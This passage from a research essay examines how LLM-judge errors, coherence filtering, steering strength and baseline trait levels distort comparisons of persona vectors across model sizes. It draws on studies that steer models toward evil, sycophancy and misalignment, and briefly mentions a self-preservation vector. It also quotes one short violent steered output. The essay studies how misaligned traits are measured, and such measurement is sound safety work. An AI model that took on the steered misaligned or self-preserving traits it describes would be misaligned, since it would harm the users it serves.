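The measured difference then has the right sign but is too small. With both values at 0.9, a true difference of 10 percentage points is measured as 8.

The problem is more serious when the judge's accuracy depends on which model it is scoring. For example, a fluent large model and a clumsy small one might both show a trait in 10% of their answers. If the judge detects 90% of those cases in both models but sometimes wrongly scores clumsy writing as the trait, the small model will appear to show the trait more often.

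| | Fluent model | Clumsy model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Observed rate | 10.8% | 18.0% |
| Rate corrected with the model's own specificity | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Rate corrected with the average specificity (0.94) | 5.7% | 14.3% |

The small model appears to show the trait much more often, although both models show it equally often. Half of the small model's flagged answers don't show the trait. Specificity matters so much here because 90% of the answers are trait-free. Lowering sensitivity instead of specificity by 0.08 would have changed the observed rate by less than 1 percentage point. Sensitivity matters more during extraction, when most answers to a trait prompt should show the trait.

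The corrected rates come from solving the equation for $p$:

$$p=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{J}$$

This correction recovers the truth if it uses separate values for each model. Using the average specificity instead increases the false gap from 7.2 to 8.6 percentage points, so a correction based on pooled data is worse than no correction.

The numbers in this example are invented, but there is some reason to expect judges to react to clumsy writing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work in which language models grading essays penalised minor errors that people overlooked. Nadaf warns that a judge looking for harmful content can score nonsense as misaligned, which is one reason for discarding incoherent answers. Neither source shows how large the effect is for readable but awkward text, and its direction may depend on the trait. A judge could mistake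 awkward phrasing for coldness, for example, but is less likely to mistake it for flattery.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge can be much more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known solutions. $J$ measures a judge's accuracy, where 1 means perfect marking and 0 means the verdict carries no information.

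| Subject | Judge | $J$ on answers from Gemma 3 12B | $J$ on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

In biology, both judges were much less accurate on the larger model's answers, the opposite of the invented example. Perhaps its wrong answers were more convincing, but the models also come from different families, so the gap may be unrelated to size. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, the estimated difference in accuracy had the wrong sign and a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. In mathematics, the differences in the judges' accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Even there, Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts put the less accurate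 model 4.6 percentage points ahead, when it was actually 0.3 points behind.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

A judge's scores also depend on the wording of the request. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges from six providers on 880 items that people had already labelled. Each judge saw every item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a paraphrase of it. The researchers calculated how often a judge's verdicts agreed across the two wordings, then subtracted how often they agreed when the wording stayed the same, to remove the judge's ordinary inconsistency from the result.

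Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks: checking facts, choosing the more relevant passage, choosing the better response, and rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The effect on coherence ratings was the largest, roughly three times that on the next most affected task. Some of this difference may be due to the five possible scores, since a change from 3 to 4 counts as a disagreement, but coherence was still the most affected task after the researchers reduced the scale to two classes. A judge's size did not predict its stability within a model family.

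This matters for persona vectors because the coherence filter uses this kind of rating, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. Using the same wording for every model is only a partial precaution. If that wording makes the judge stricter about awkward sentences, the filter could remove more of a small model's responses but hardly any more of a large model's. *JudgeSense* did not vary the model that wrote the text, so it can't rule this out. Researchers could score a sample from each model size under two wordings and check whether the difference between sizes stays the same.

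### Family, length and the strength of the judged model

Judges may favour their own answers or those of related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with known answers and found signs that judges were relatively generous to models from their own family. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges looking for medical errors also seemed at first to favour models from their own family, but this preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of error.

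Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, also looked for a family effect in answers that a person had labelled, and found no clear sign of favouritism. Many of the answers came from the same family as one of their judges, Llama 3.1 70B. This judge's agreement with the person fell by 0.103 on answers from other families, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement fell by 0.043 for their other judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and by more than 0.28 for two alternatives they had considered.

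If a judge's preference for a model family were fixed, it would affect every size in that family and mostly cancel when the sizes are compared. But the preference might vary with size. If the judge is from the same family, the largest model's writing could resemble the judge's most closely. The risk seems greatest when only one of the compared models is also the judge, as when gpt-oss-20b scores its own answers and those of a smaller model.

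There is better evidence that judges prefer longer text, but again it mostly concerns the judge's size. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges by adding meaningless padding to answers. The measured preference for padding was 0.547 with Qwen3-1.7B as the judge and about 0.13 with much stronger MiniMax models. If larger models in a series write longer answers, a judge with this preference could make a difference in length look like a difference in the trait. It is unclear how much this applies to persona-vector judges, which usually score one answer at a time instead of choosing between two. Reporting the average answer length for each model would at least show whether the lengths differ.

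None of these experiments measured self-preference, family preference or length preference across several sizes of the judged model. The closest result is also from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which plots each judge's error against the true accuracy of the model it judges. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't reward a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. This would flatten a trend across sizes at the largest sizes. It should affect traits such as hallucination, where the judge has to know the facts, more than humour or cruelty.

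Domingues and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on model size. They fine-tuned eight models, including two sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3, on thirteen harmful datasets. They measured how much misaligned behaviour increased on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the maximum), and both judges scored every answer.

| Model | Increase according to Llama 3.1 70B | Increase according to GPT-4.1-mini |
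|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.208 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.194 | 0.200 |

Gemma's increases were somewhat larger when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, but the difference between the two sizes hardly depended on the judge in either family. This is encouraging for comparisons within a family, although it would not reveal an error that both judges share. The measure also compares each model with itself before fine-tuning, which removes some of the judge's error. Comparing trait levels between models does not remove that error.

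### Weighted scores, several judges and human labels

Probability-weighted scores work well against the boundary problem. Domingues and colleagues used them and tried fifteen combinations of cut-offs for coherence and misalignment, and the ranking of eight models changed by at most one swap between neighbours. But a weighted score still depends on the judge's ratings, so if the judge misclassifies clumsiness as a trait, the weighted score will contain the same error.

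The method also requires a judge that writes each score as a single token. Nadaf's judge wrote numbers one digit at a time, so reading the probabilities of the first token would have turned a coherence score of 85 into an 8. Every answer would have failed the coherence threshold, without any error message. Nadaf avoided this by having the judge write complete scores in a fixed format, which led to the coarse scores described above.

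A scale from 0 to 9 also avoids the problem. When Domingues and colleagues tried it with Llama 3.1 70B, the verdict on misalignment changed for only 3.1% of answers, but the judge became worse at detecting refusals. Some newer judges are unsuitable on either scale because OpenAI's original GPT-5 models do not return the necessary probabilities and GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for them. Later GPT-5 versions return at most five probabilities, down from twenty in the previous generation.

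Adding votes or judges improves scoring only modestly. Asking the same judge again barely helps, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on one test rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.482 with a majority of five. Combining different judges helps somewhat more. In the clinical study, the score for telling safe from unsafe actions rose from 0.81 with the best single judge to about 0.85 with six judges combined. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence from more than 350 models that the larger, more accurate ones tend to make the same errors, even if they come from different companies.

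The two judges in the panel used by Domingues and colleagues may share errors. Averaged over eight behaviours, their agreement with each other was 0.80, but their agreement with the human labels was only 0.59 and 0.60. Shared errors would explain this gap, although the labels came from one person and the labelled answers deliberately included many difficult cases. On the answers used to select the judges, the panel's average score agreed with the person's labels about as well as Llama 3.1 70B's score did alone (0.729 against 0.740). I'd therefore use a second judge mainly to check whether a result depends on the first.

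Of these remedies, only human labels can reveal an error common to all the judges. A single agreement figure can still hide large differences between groups of answers. In the same study, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with the person ranged from 0.30 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to 1.00 for hostility towards humans, with only about 22 answers per behaviour. A comparison of sizes needs separate labels for each model and trait, with enough answers with and without the trait to estimate both sensitivity and specificity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a way to include these error rates in the estimate and let them vary between groups of outputs, which could be model sizes.

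Labeling enough answers is manageable for a few traits. With 100 trait-free answers per model, the standard error of the difference between specificities of 0.98 and 0.90 is about 3.3 percentage points, so the 8-point difference would usually be detectable. With only 20, the standard error is 7.4 points and the difference would usually be missed. The labelers should not know which model wrote each answer, though the style may reveal the model, and human readers can be biased against clumsy writing too.

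When the trait is rare in ordinary answers, researchers can also check the judge's specificity without human labels. Nadaf had the judge score 400 answers from the original model, before fine-tuning, and it flagged none as misaligned. False positives count toward the observed rate, so a rate near zero means there are few of them. Repeating this for every model in a series would show whether the judge mistakes any model's normal style for the trait. This check wouldn't cover steered answers, which can be much clumsier than ordinary ones, so researchers would still need human labels for a sample of those.

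## Steering Qwen2.5-14B at rising strength: what the coherence filter removes

Among 2,100 answers from models Nadaf fine-tuned on bad data, the lowest coherence score was 70, so a threshold of 50 removed none. But when Nadaf steered the original Qwen2.5-14B at ten strengths, nearly every answer at the higher strengths fell below the threshold. Whether the model then seemed more or less misaligned depended on how those answers counted toward the misalignment rate.

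### The results at ten strengths

Nadaf steered with the leading direction of the persona subspace, which came from reading the same response behind two opposite prompts. At layers 18, 24 and 30, the steering replaced the activation $h$ of every token with

$$h+\alpha\,s_\ell\,\hat u_\ell$$

where $\hat u_\ell$ is the direction scaled to length one and $s_\ell$ is the median residual norm at that layer on neutral prompts. The coefficient $\alpha$ is therefore a relative strength: at 0.30, the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation. Nadaf repeated the experiment with a random vector of the same length. Each combination of vector and strength produced 700 answers to 83 questions. Misaligned answers again had to score below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The mean alignment score covers all answers, coherent or not.

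| Strength | Persona: misaligned | Persona: coherent | Persona: mean alignment | Random: misaligned | Random: coherent | Random: mean alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 94.0 | 0.0% | 100% | 95.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 90.9 | 0.0% | 100% | 95.2 |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 79.9 | 0.0% | 100% | 95.1 |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 61.5 | 0.0% | 100% | 94.8 |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 38.8 | 0.0% | 100% | 94.7 |
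| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 7.0 | 1.6% | 86.9% | 72.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.3 |
| 1.00 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 28.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.1 |
| 1.25 | 1.6% | 3.4% | 25.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 |
| 1.50 | 2.3% | 5.7% | 28.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.3 |

Up to a strength of 0.30, misalignment rose steadily and almost every answer stayed coherent. The random vector produced no misaligned answers in this range, so the rise must depend on the direction of the push and not only on its size. However, Nadaf drew just one random vector.

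At 0.50 the misalignment rate fell to 5.4%, but more than 95% of the answers were now incoherent, and 87.4% of the coherent ones were misaligned. The 87.4% figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 33 answers, but it gives no sign that the model had recovered. Nadaf tested no strength between 0.30 and 0.50, so the true peak of the curve could be anywhere in that gap.

Nadaf anticipated the problem and decided before the run to fit a slope only up to a strength of 0.30. In that range, misalignment rose by about 22 percentage points for each 0.1 of added strength, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 points.

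The random vector is a weaker control at strength 0.50, where it left 86.9% of answers coherent, compared with 4.7% for the persona vector. Vectors of equal length can evidently damage the text to very different degrees.

Other models show the same rise and fall. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that trait scores usually peaked at moderate coefficients, while coherence fell steadily as steering got stronger. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier than personas such as character archetypes. A single strength can therefore lie before the peak for one trait and past it for another. The same could happen with two models, especially if the larger one tolerates stronger steering.

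### Which answers the rate includes

Nadaf's appendix on the judge defines the misalignment rate as the share of all answers that meet both conditions. An incoherent answer can never count as misaligned, but it stays in the total. If every answer has equal weight,

$$\text{rate among all answers}=\text{share coherent}\times\text{rate among coherent answers}$$

As steering strength rose from 0.30 to 0.50, the share of coherent answers that were misaligned rose from about 46% to 87%, but the share of all answers that were coherent fell from 98% to 5%. The published rate is the product of these two shares, so it fell. Nadaf calls this a collapse of the denominator, which describes the rate among coherent answers. In the published rate, the denominator is all answers and stays the same, while the number of answers that could count as misaligned collapses.

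At strength 0.50, the formula gives 0.047 × 0.874, or 4.1%, but the published misalignment rate is 5.4%. Nadaf averages within each question first and then across questions, so the rate can exceed the coherent share of 4.7%. Eight questions had 50 answers each and the other 75 had four each, so an answer to a four-answer question counts 12.5 times as much as an answer to a 50-answer question. The higher published rate suggests that the coherent answers were spread unevenly over the questions, although Nadaf's exclusion of some answers by topic may also contribute.

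Other studies use a different denominator. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, remove incoherent answers before computing the rate. Under their rule, the result at 0.50 would be about 87% and the curve would keep rising. Domingues and colleagues also use only coherent answers. They keep refusals in the total for behaviours where refusing is the aligned response, but leave them out for behaviours that require comparing an answer with a reference, which raises the rate for a model that refuses often.

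Saxena compares 8B, 12B and 14B models under nearly the same two conditions as Nadaf. Each condition has 400 sampled answers, and the main results fit whole numbers out of 400, so the total probably also includes incoherent answers. These rates measure a different quantity from those of Dubiński and colleagues.

Smaller choices about weighting and which answers to include also change the measured misalignment rate. At a strength of 0.30, Nadaf's 700 answers give a rate of 45.4% if every question counts equally and 50.4% if every answer does. Including answers on topics close to the narrow training data raises the 50.4% to 58.3%. The slope is positive under all three conventions, so the conclusion that misalignment rises with strength is more reliable than any particular rate.

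### Two models with 100 answers each

Suppose a small model and a large one each give 100 answers under the same conditions. The coherence filter removes more of the small model's answers.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 40 | 95 |
| Coherent answers that show the trait | 20 | 30 |
| Trait rate among coherent answers | 50% | 32% |
| Trait rate among all answers | 20% | 30% |

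The small model ranks first by one rate and second by the other, though both rates use the same answers and scores. The rate among all answers measures how often a model gives a readable answer that shows the trait, so it is useful for estimating what users would encounter. But the small model's incoherence lowers this rate, as does any lack of the trait. The rate among coherent answers avoids this problem, but it represents the model's general tendency only if the discarded answers would have shown the trait equally often.

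There is little reason to expect the answers that pass the coherence filter to be representative of all the answers. Steering strong enough to produce the trait may also make the text incoherent, in which case the filter removes the answers that steering affected most. The surviving answers may also come mainly from easy questions, which may bring out the trait more or less than hard ones do. In Nadaf's fine-tuned models, the misalignment rate varied from zero on some questions to nearly half on others, so a change in the mix of questions could change the average substantially.

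Answers that the coherence filter discards can also show the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues print steered continuations that are barely coherent but clearly malicious. In one, a man is about to get into bed with a friend when she shoots him in the face. It scored 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence.

Using the judge's trait scores for incoherent answers would not solve the problem. At strengths of 0.75 and above, the random vector made every answer incoherent, and mean alignment was between 14 and 21, well below the cut-off of 30. Without the coherence filter, the random vector would therefore have appeared to cause strong misalignment. The low scores probably reflect incoherence rather than harmful content, since the same vector caused almost no misalignment in coherent answers.

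Removing the filter can also make strong steering look weaker than it is. If the trait is humour, for example, the judge will probably give gibberish a low score.

### The filter during extraction

The same selection can happen earlier, when researchers filter the responses used to build the vector. There are good reasons to filter then. If garbled responses are equally common under both prompts, they add noise and dilute the difference between the averages. If they are more common under the trait prompt, the vector will point partly from normal text towards garbled text, and steering with it may damage the model's writing for reasons unrelated to the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider filtering necessary for a meaningful direction, especially for models with weak language skills.

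Their study shows what happens to such a model, although it follows one model, OLMo-3-7B, through training instead of comparing sizes. At the earliest checkpoints, they could not build some vectors because the responses were incoherent or did not express the trait. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of training. They treat this as a conservative estimate, since the model may represent a trait before it can write fluently enough to pass the filter. By the same reasoning, a very small model that yields no vector may still represent the trait.

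The responses used to build the vectors also changed in content. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model label the kinds of evil and sycophancy in them. Sadism became more common early in training, and sycophancy that avoided addressing a problem directly became less common. The vectors at different checkpoints were therefore built from somewhat different versions of each trait.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. The changing content may explain part of that difference, as may noise from a small number of surviving responses or a real change in how the model represents the trait. The same three explanations would apply to a difference between a small and a large model.

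Uneven survival can also bring the subject of the questions into the vector. Suppose that question $q$ contributes $b_q$ to the activation whichever prompt the model receives, and that showing the trait adds $u_q$. Let $w_q^+$ and $w_q^-$ be the shares of the surviving trait-showing and trait-free responses that answer question $q$. The persona vector is then

$$v=\sum_q w_q^+u_q+\sum_q\left(w_q^+-w_q^-\right)b_q$$

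The first sum is the effect of the trait, weighted towards the questions on which trait-showing responses survive the filter most often. The second sum is unrelated to the trait and disappears only if both sides have the same mix of questions.

For example, a small model might write readable kind answers about both office disputes and medical decisions, but readable cruel answers only about office disputes. Its "cruelty" vector would then point partly from medical topics towards office topics. A large model would have almost none of this error if nearly all its responses passed the filter. None of these studies measured which questions models of different sizes fail on, so the size of the effect is unknown.

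Filtering only one side would make a mismatch more likely. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) extracts a self-preservation vector from three models, including Qwen3-8B, and describes its filter only for the trait-showing side, where responses had to score above 50.

The unfiltered variant by Kocielnik and colleagues avoids any mismatch because every question contributes equally to both sides, but it keeps irrelevant responses.

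### Making the surviving answers comparable

The most direct remedy is to compare the models only on questions whose answers pass the coherence filter in every model. In the invented example, suppose half of each model's 100 answers were to easy questions and half to hard ones.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: coherent answers | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Easy questions: coherent answers with the trait | 20 (50%) | 25 (50%) |
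| Hard questions: coherent answers | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Hard questions: coherent answers with the trait | none | 5 (11%) |

The totals are the same as before, but on the easy questions both models show the trait in half of their coherent answers. The small model's overall rate was higher only because none of its coherent answers were to hard questions. This doesn't prove that the models are equally inclined to the trait, because the filter still removed ten of the small model's answers to easy questions, and there is no evidence of how it would behave on hard ones.

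For extraction, researchers could keep a question only if enough responses pass the coherence filter under both prompts in every model, then use the same number of responses per question. This makes the second sum in the formula zero and gives every model the same weights in the first sum. Averaging within each question before averaging across questions would balance the questions equally well without discarding extra responses, but a question with only one or two remaining responses would add a lot of noise. A very weak model could leave few questions for the whole comparison, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis without the smallest model.

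Researchers should also report how many answers pass the coherence filter for each model, prompt and steering strength, because a rate based on few answers is less reliable. Nadaf tested whether models kept the narrow bad behaviour they were trained on, scoring only coherent answers on the subject of that training. The ordinary fine-tuned models showed the behaviour in 90% of 824 answers, and those trained with the persona subspace removed showed it in none of 236. In a repeat with a different training set, the models trained with the subspace removed again showed it in none, but only five answers were scored.

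Reporting results at several cut-offs shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of cut-off. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reported misalignment rates at five alignment-score cut-offs from 20 to 40. At every cut-off, the rate fell in more than 96% of 75 training runs. The training mainly removed borderline answers and had less effect on those scoring below 20, which a single cut-off would have hidden.

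Dubiński and colleagues' judge instructions describe an answer that scores 50 for coherence as one that "kind of makes sense but seems a bit confused". In one set of tests, they raised the threshold to 99 to keep only clearly coherent answers. A threshold that high would probably remove far more of a small model's answers than a large one's, so a difference between sizes that appears only at that threshold may be caused by the filter.

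For extraction, this check requires the activations of rejected responses. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) tested several stricter selections of responses, but it saved activations only for responses that had passed the first filter. The test could therefore measure the effect of tightening the filter, but not the effect of using one at all. Saving every activation would let researchers build the vector with and without the filter and measure the angle between the two versions in each model.

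A model's trait rate across all its answers is lowest if none of the discarded answers showed the trait and highest if all of them did. In the invented example, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80% for the small model and from 30% to 35% for the large one, so the data do not establish which model shows the trait more. The small model would certainly have the higher rate if more than 15 of its 60 discarded answers showed the trait, and the lower rate if fewer than 10 did. Human readers might be able to settle this from a sample of those answers.

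For Nadaf's persona vector, the lower and upper limits are roughly 45% and 47% at a steering strength of 0.30, but about 4% and 99% at 0.50. Comparisons between model sizes are therefore most informative at strengths where nearly all answers remain coherent in every model, even if the largest model could remain coherent at higher strengths.

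## Fifty-three traits in two models: differing baseline trait levels

Even if every answer is coherent and the judge scores it correctly, the gain from steering depends on how strongly the model showed the trait before steering. The broadest evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b in July 2026. They wanted to know which traits each model shows by default, which appear only with steering, and which do not appear even with steering.

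### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

The traits belong to four domains. Clinician traits, such as empathy, describe how a model responds to a patient. Elementary-education traits, such as patience, describe how it responds to a child. Agentic traits, such as resourcefulness, describe how it carries out tasks. Generic traits include sycophancy, humour, anger and the Big Five.

For each trait, Zeng and colleagues steered at five to seven layers with coefficients up to 2.5, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 100. The baselines and gains are averages over those layers, with the gain measured at the highest coefficient. They then used these rules:

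- **Natural:** the baseline is at least 70 and the gain is at most 10.
- **Steerable:** the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at least 10, with scores tending to rise with strength in at least one layer.
- **Intractable:** the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at most 10, or the method yields no usable vector.

The table lists the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits in that order.

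| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Elementary education | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to only 18 because "evil" is missing. This hardly affects the comparison, since evil's gain in Qwen3-8B was neither among the five largest nor among the five smallest. Without it, that model's other 18 traits must average between 20.5 and 22.5. Humour matters more, because steering gpt-oss-20b towards it lowered the humour score by 27.4 points. Without humour, the model's generic average would be 13.6 instead of 11.3.

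The models differ in family and post-training as well as size, so size may not be why traits appear harder to steer in the larger model. Even the difference in size is unclear, since gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, so it scored its own answers as well as Qwen's. Zeng and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1-mini as a judge on three traits and found similar trends, but they used answers from a third model, so the comparison could not test whether gpt-oss-20b favours its own.

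Different baselines probably explain part of the gap in the generic domain, where gpt-oss-20b had more than twice as many natural traits. They are a less convincing explanation for the clinician traits, because the two models had the same six natural traits and the same number of steerable ones, yet the mean gain was 6.8 points lower in gpt-oss-20b. Perhaps a coefficient of 2.5 produced a smaller change relative to that model's activations. Averaging over layers could also lower the gain of a model that responds well at only one or two layers.

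### The ceiling of the judge's scale

A model that scores 75 without steering can gain at most 25 points. If it scores above 90, it cannot gain more than 10, so the trait counts as natural under the rules however well the vector works. The small gains for agentic traits are therefore poor evidence that either model represents those traits weakly.

In gpt-oss-20b, for example, optimism started at 76.0 and gained 10.3 points, 43% of the 24 available. The same gain from a baseline of 20 would have been only 13% of the available points. Zeng and colleagues call optimism steerable, but strictly none of the three rules covers it, because its baseline is too high for a steerable trait and its gain is slightly too large for a natural one.

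Optimism passed the cut-off by 0.3 points, which is well within sampling error. For the 22 traits with complete records, scores had a standard deviation of about 12 without steering and 17 at the highest coefficient, with about 200 answers each. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the gain at one layer would be about 1.5 points. Moving the gain cut-off from 10 to 5 or 15 changed up to ten labels per model.

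Some labels also seem to depart from the rules. Zeng and colleagues tested a shortcut that predicts a trait's label from its baseline alone. Nine traits had a baseline below 70 in this test, but Zeng and colleagues labeled them "natural" in the full audit. A trait with such a baseline and a small gain is intractable under the stated rules. They may have measured the shortcut's baselines on different answers, but the line between a default trait and one that resists steering is evidently less sharp than it appears from the counts.

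The ceiling can hide an effect completely. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) gave 13 models descriptions of 275 characters and measured how often they agreed with a user's opinion. Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, agreed every time, with or without a character. The correlation between a character's agreeableness and the model's sycophancy was therefore close to zero, compared with 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The character could still have influenced Qwen3 0.6B internally, but the test had no room to register an increase. The result may also reflect the scoring method, which relied on keywords and patterns. A small model that opens every answer with the same agreeable phrase could score 100% whatever it wrote next.

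However, limited room to rise doesn't fully explain small gains. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that steering had little effect both on traits that started very high, such as agreeableness at 4.2, and on traits that started very low, such as neuroticism at 1.6. The neuroticism score had plenty of room to rise, so something else must have limited its gain.

Baselines also affect the results of steering with two vectors at once. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of generic traits in Qwen3-8B. In 40 pairs, all made up of two steerable traits, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. Zeng and colleagues describe natural traits as anchors that prevent such a collapse. A simpler explanation is that a natural trait scores highly even without its vector, so interference between the two vectors would lower its score less.

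### What the persona vector leaves out

A persona vector is calculated without the model's ordinary answers, so its length does not indicate where the unprompted model lies between the two prompted states.

Suppose two models both score 95 when told to be sycophantic and 5 when told not to be, but without instructions the first scores 20 and the second 80. Their vectors could be equally long. If steering can bring each model up to 95, the scores will rise by 75 and 15 points, whereas steering both down to 5 would lower them by 15 and 75. The first model would therefore appear more steerable in a study that only tried to increase sycophancy, and the second would in a study that only tried to reduce it.

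Real models of similar size can differ in this way. In Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Gemma 2 27B chose the sycophantic answer to 59.7% of questions and Qwen 3 32B to 84%, so the rate could rise by about 40 points in Gemma but only 16 in Qwen. Kelkar and colleagues mainly tried to lower the rate, using vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, and it fell more in Qwen.

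Some of that difference may have little to do with sycophancy. The questions had two possible answers, so a model that answered at random would be sycophantic about half the time. Damage that made the models answer at random could therefore lower Qwen's rate by 34 points, but Gemma's by less than 10. Random vectors reduced sycophancy more in Qwen, by an average of 0.76 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 in Gemma, although the effects of the ten vectors varied widely in Qwen. A high baseline thus limits the effect of steering upwards and can exaggerate the effect of steering downwards.

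### Where differences in the baseline come from

Post-training appears to account for many baseline differences. Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist who had not seen the results which of the 17 clinician traits were desirable. The psychologist chose seven, including all six that were natural in both models. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than pre-trained ones for openness and agreeableness and lower for neuroticism. This fits the suggestion in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) that post-training moves a model towards one region of the space of possible personas.

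A model's baseline trait level can change without a new internal direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took vectors from early in OLMo-3-7B's pretraining and used them to steer the finished instruct model, where they still worked. The effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy fell mainly after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. Earlier training on example answers reduced the effect only for impoliteness. The model seems to have kept the directions, while later training changed how easily they affected its writing.

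A model's baseline also depends on the questions. Zeng and colleagues' questions for humour included "Tell me a joke", to which most ordinary answers would be humorous. Their agentic questions often describe an obstacle and ask the model how it would proceed, so a merely competent answer may score highly for resourcefulness. A model with a baseline of 80 on one set of questions could therefore have plenty of room to score higher on another.

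It is unclear how baselines change with size. Shah and colleagues saw no clear relationship between size and how much a character's agreeableness affected sycophancy, and their baselines show no clear trend with size either: 100% at 0.6B, 37% at 1B, 51% at 6B and 39% at 20B, in models from different families. But in *SycoPhantasy* (2026), sycophancy fell sharply with size among small vision-language models, with a correlation of −0.96 between the sycophancy rate and the logarithm of the parameter count. Those models were scoring fantasy characters, which is quite different from responding to a user's opinion. If a series of models followed that pattern, the larger ones would start less sycophantic and have more room to become sycophantic, so steering gains could rise with size even if every model responded equally well to the vector.

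### Missing vectors and refusal

In the extreme case, the method yields no vector for a trait. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b for evil responses, it refused to produce any, so there was no average for evil responses from which to subtract the average for responses without the trait. A direction taken from a fine-tuned relative of the model still affected the original. So a vector may be missing because the model was trained to refuse, rather than because it lacks a representation of the trait. The effect does not prove that the original model uses the same direction for evil, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim that it does. They did not test random vectors of the same length, so they cannot say how much of the effect was specific to the direction.

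A very small model may also yield no vector if it cannot write usable responses. A table that marks both cases as "not steerable" would combine two unrelated failures. Incoherent responses are more likely in weak models, and refusals are more likely in models with strong safety training. A more useful table would give separate counts of refusals, incoherent responses, and coherent responses that did not show the trait.

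Partial refusal is harder to notice. If a model refuses the most harmful questions but answers milder ones, the filter will discard the refusals and the vector will represent a milder form of the trait. A model that answers everything would get a vector for a more extreme form, but both vectors would have the same name.

Refusals also distort the baseline. A refusal to help with something cruel will probably score close to 0 for evil, which suggests that the score has room to rise across nearly the whole scale. But refusal training may limit that rise, so a small gain would reflect the training as well as the strength of the vector.

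Leaving refused traits out of an average can create a false trend across model sizes. If larger models in a series refused more of the harmful traits, their averages would include a greater share of harmless traits, which may be easier or harder to steer. Researchers should compare averages only over traits that yielded a vector in every model, and list the others separately. They should not count a missing vector as a gain of zero, because the gain was not measured.

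### Correcting for different baselines

Suppose steering raises the share of answers that show a trait from 20% to 40% in one model and from 75% to 88.9% in another. Which model responded more depends on the measure.

| | Model starting at 20% | Model starting at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 20 points | 13.9 points |
| Share of the available room | 25% | 56% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.98 | 0.98 |

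Raw gain favours the model with the lower baseline. The share of the available room is

$$g=\frac{\text{steered score}-\text{baseline}}{100-\text{baseline}}$$

and favours the model with the higher one. Physics teachers have long used this measure, under the name normalised gain, to compare classes that start with different knowledge. In test scores from 4,551 students, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, found that it was biased in favour of groups with high starting scores.

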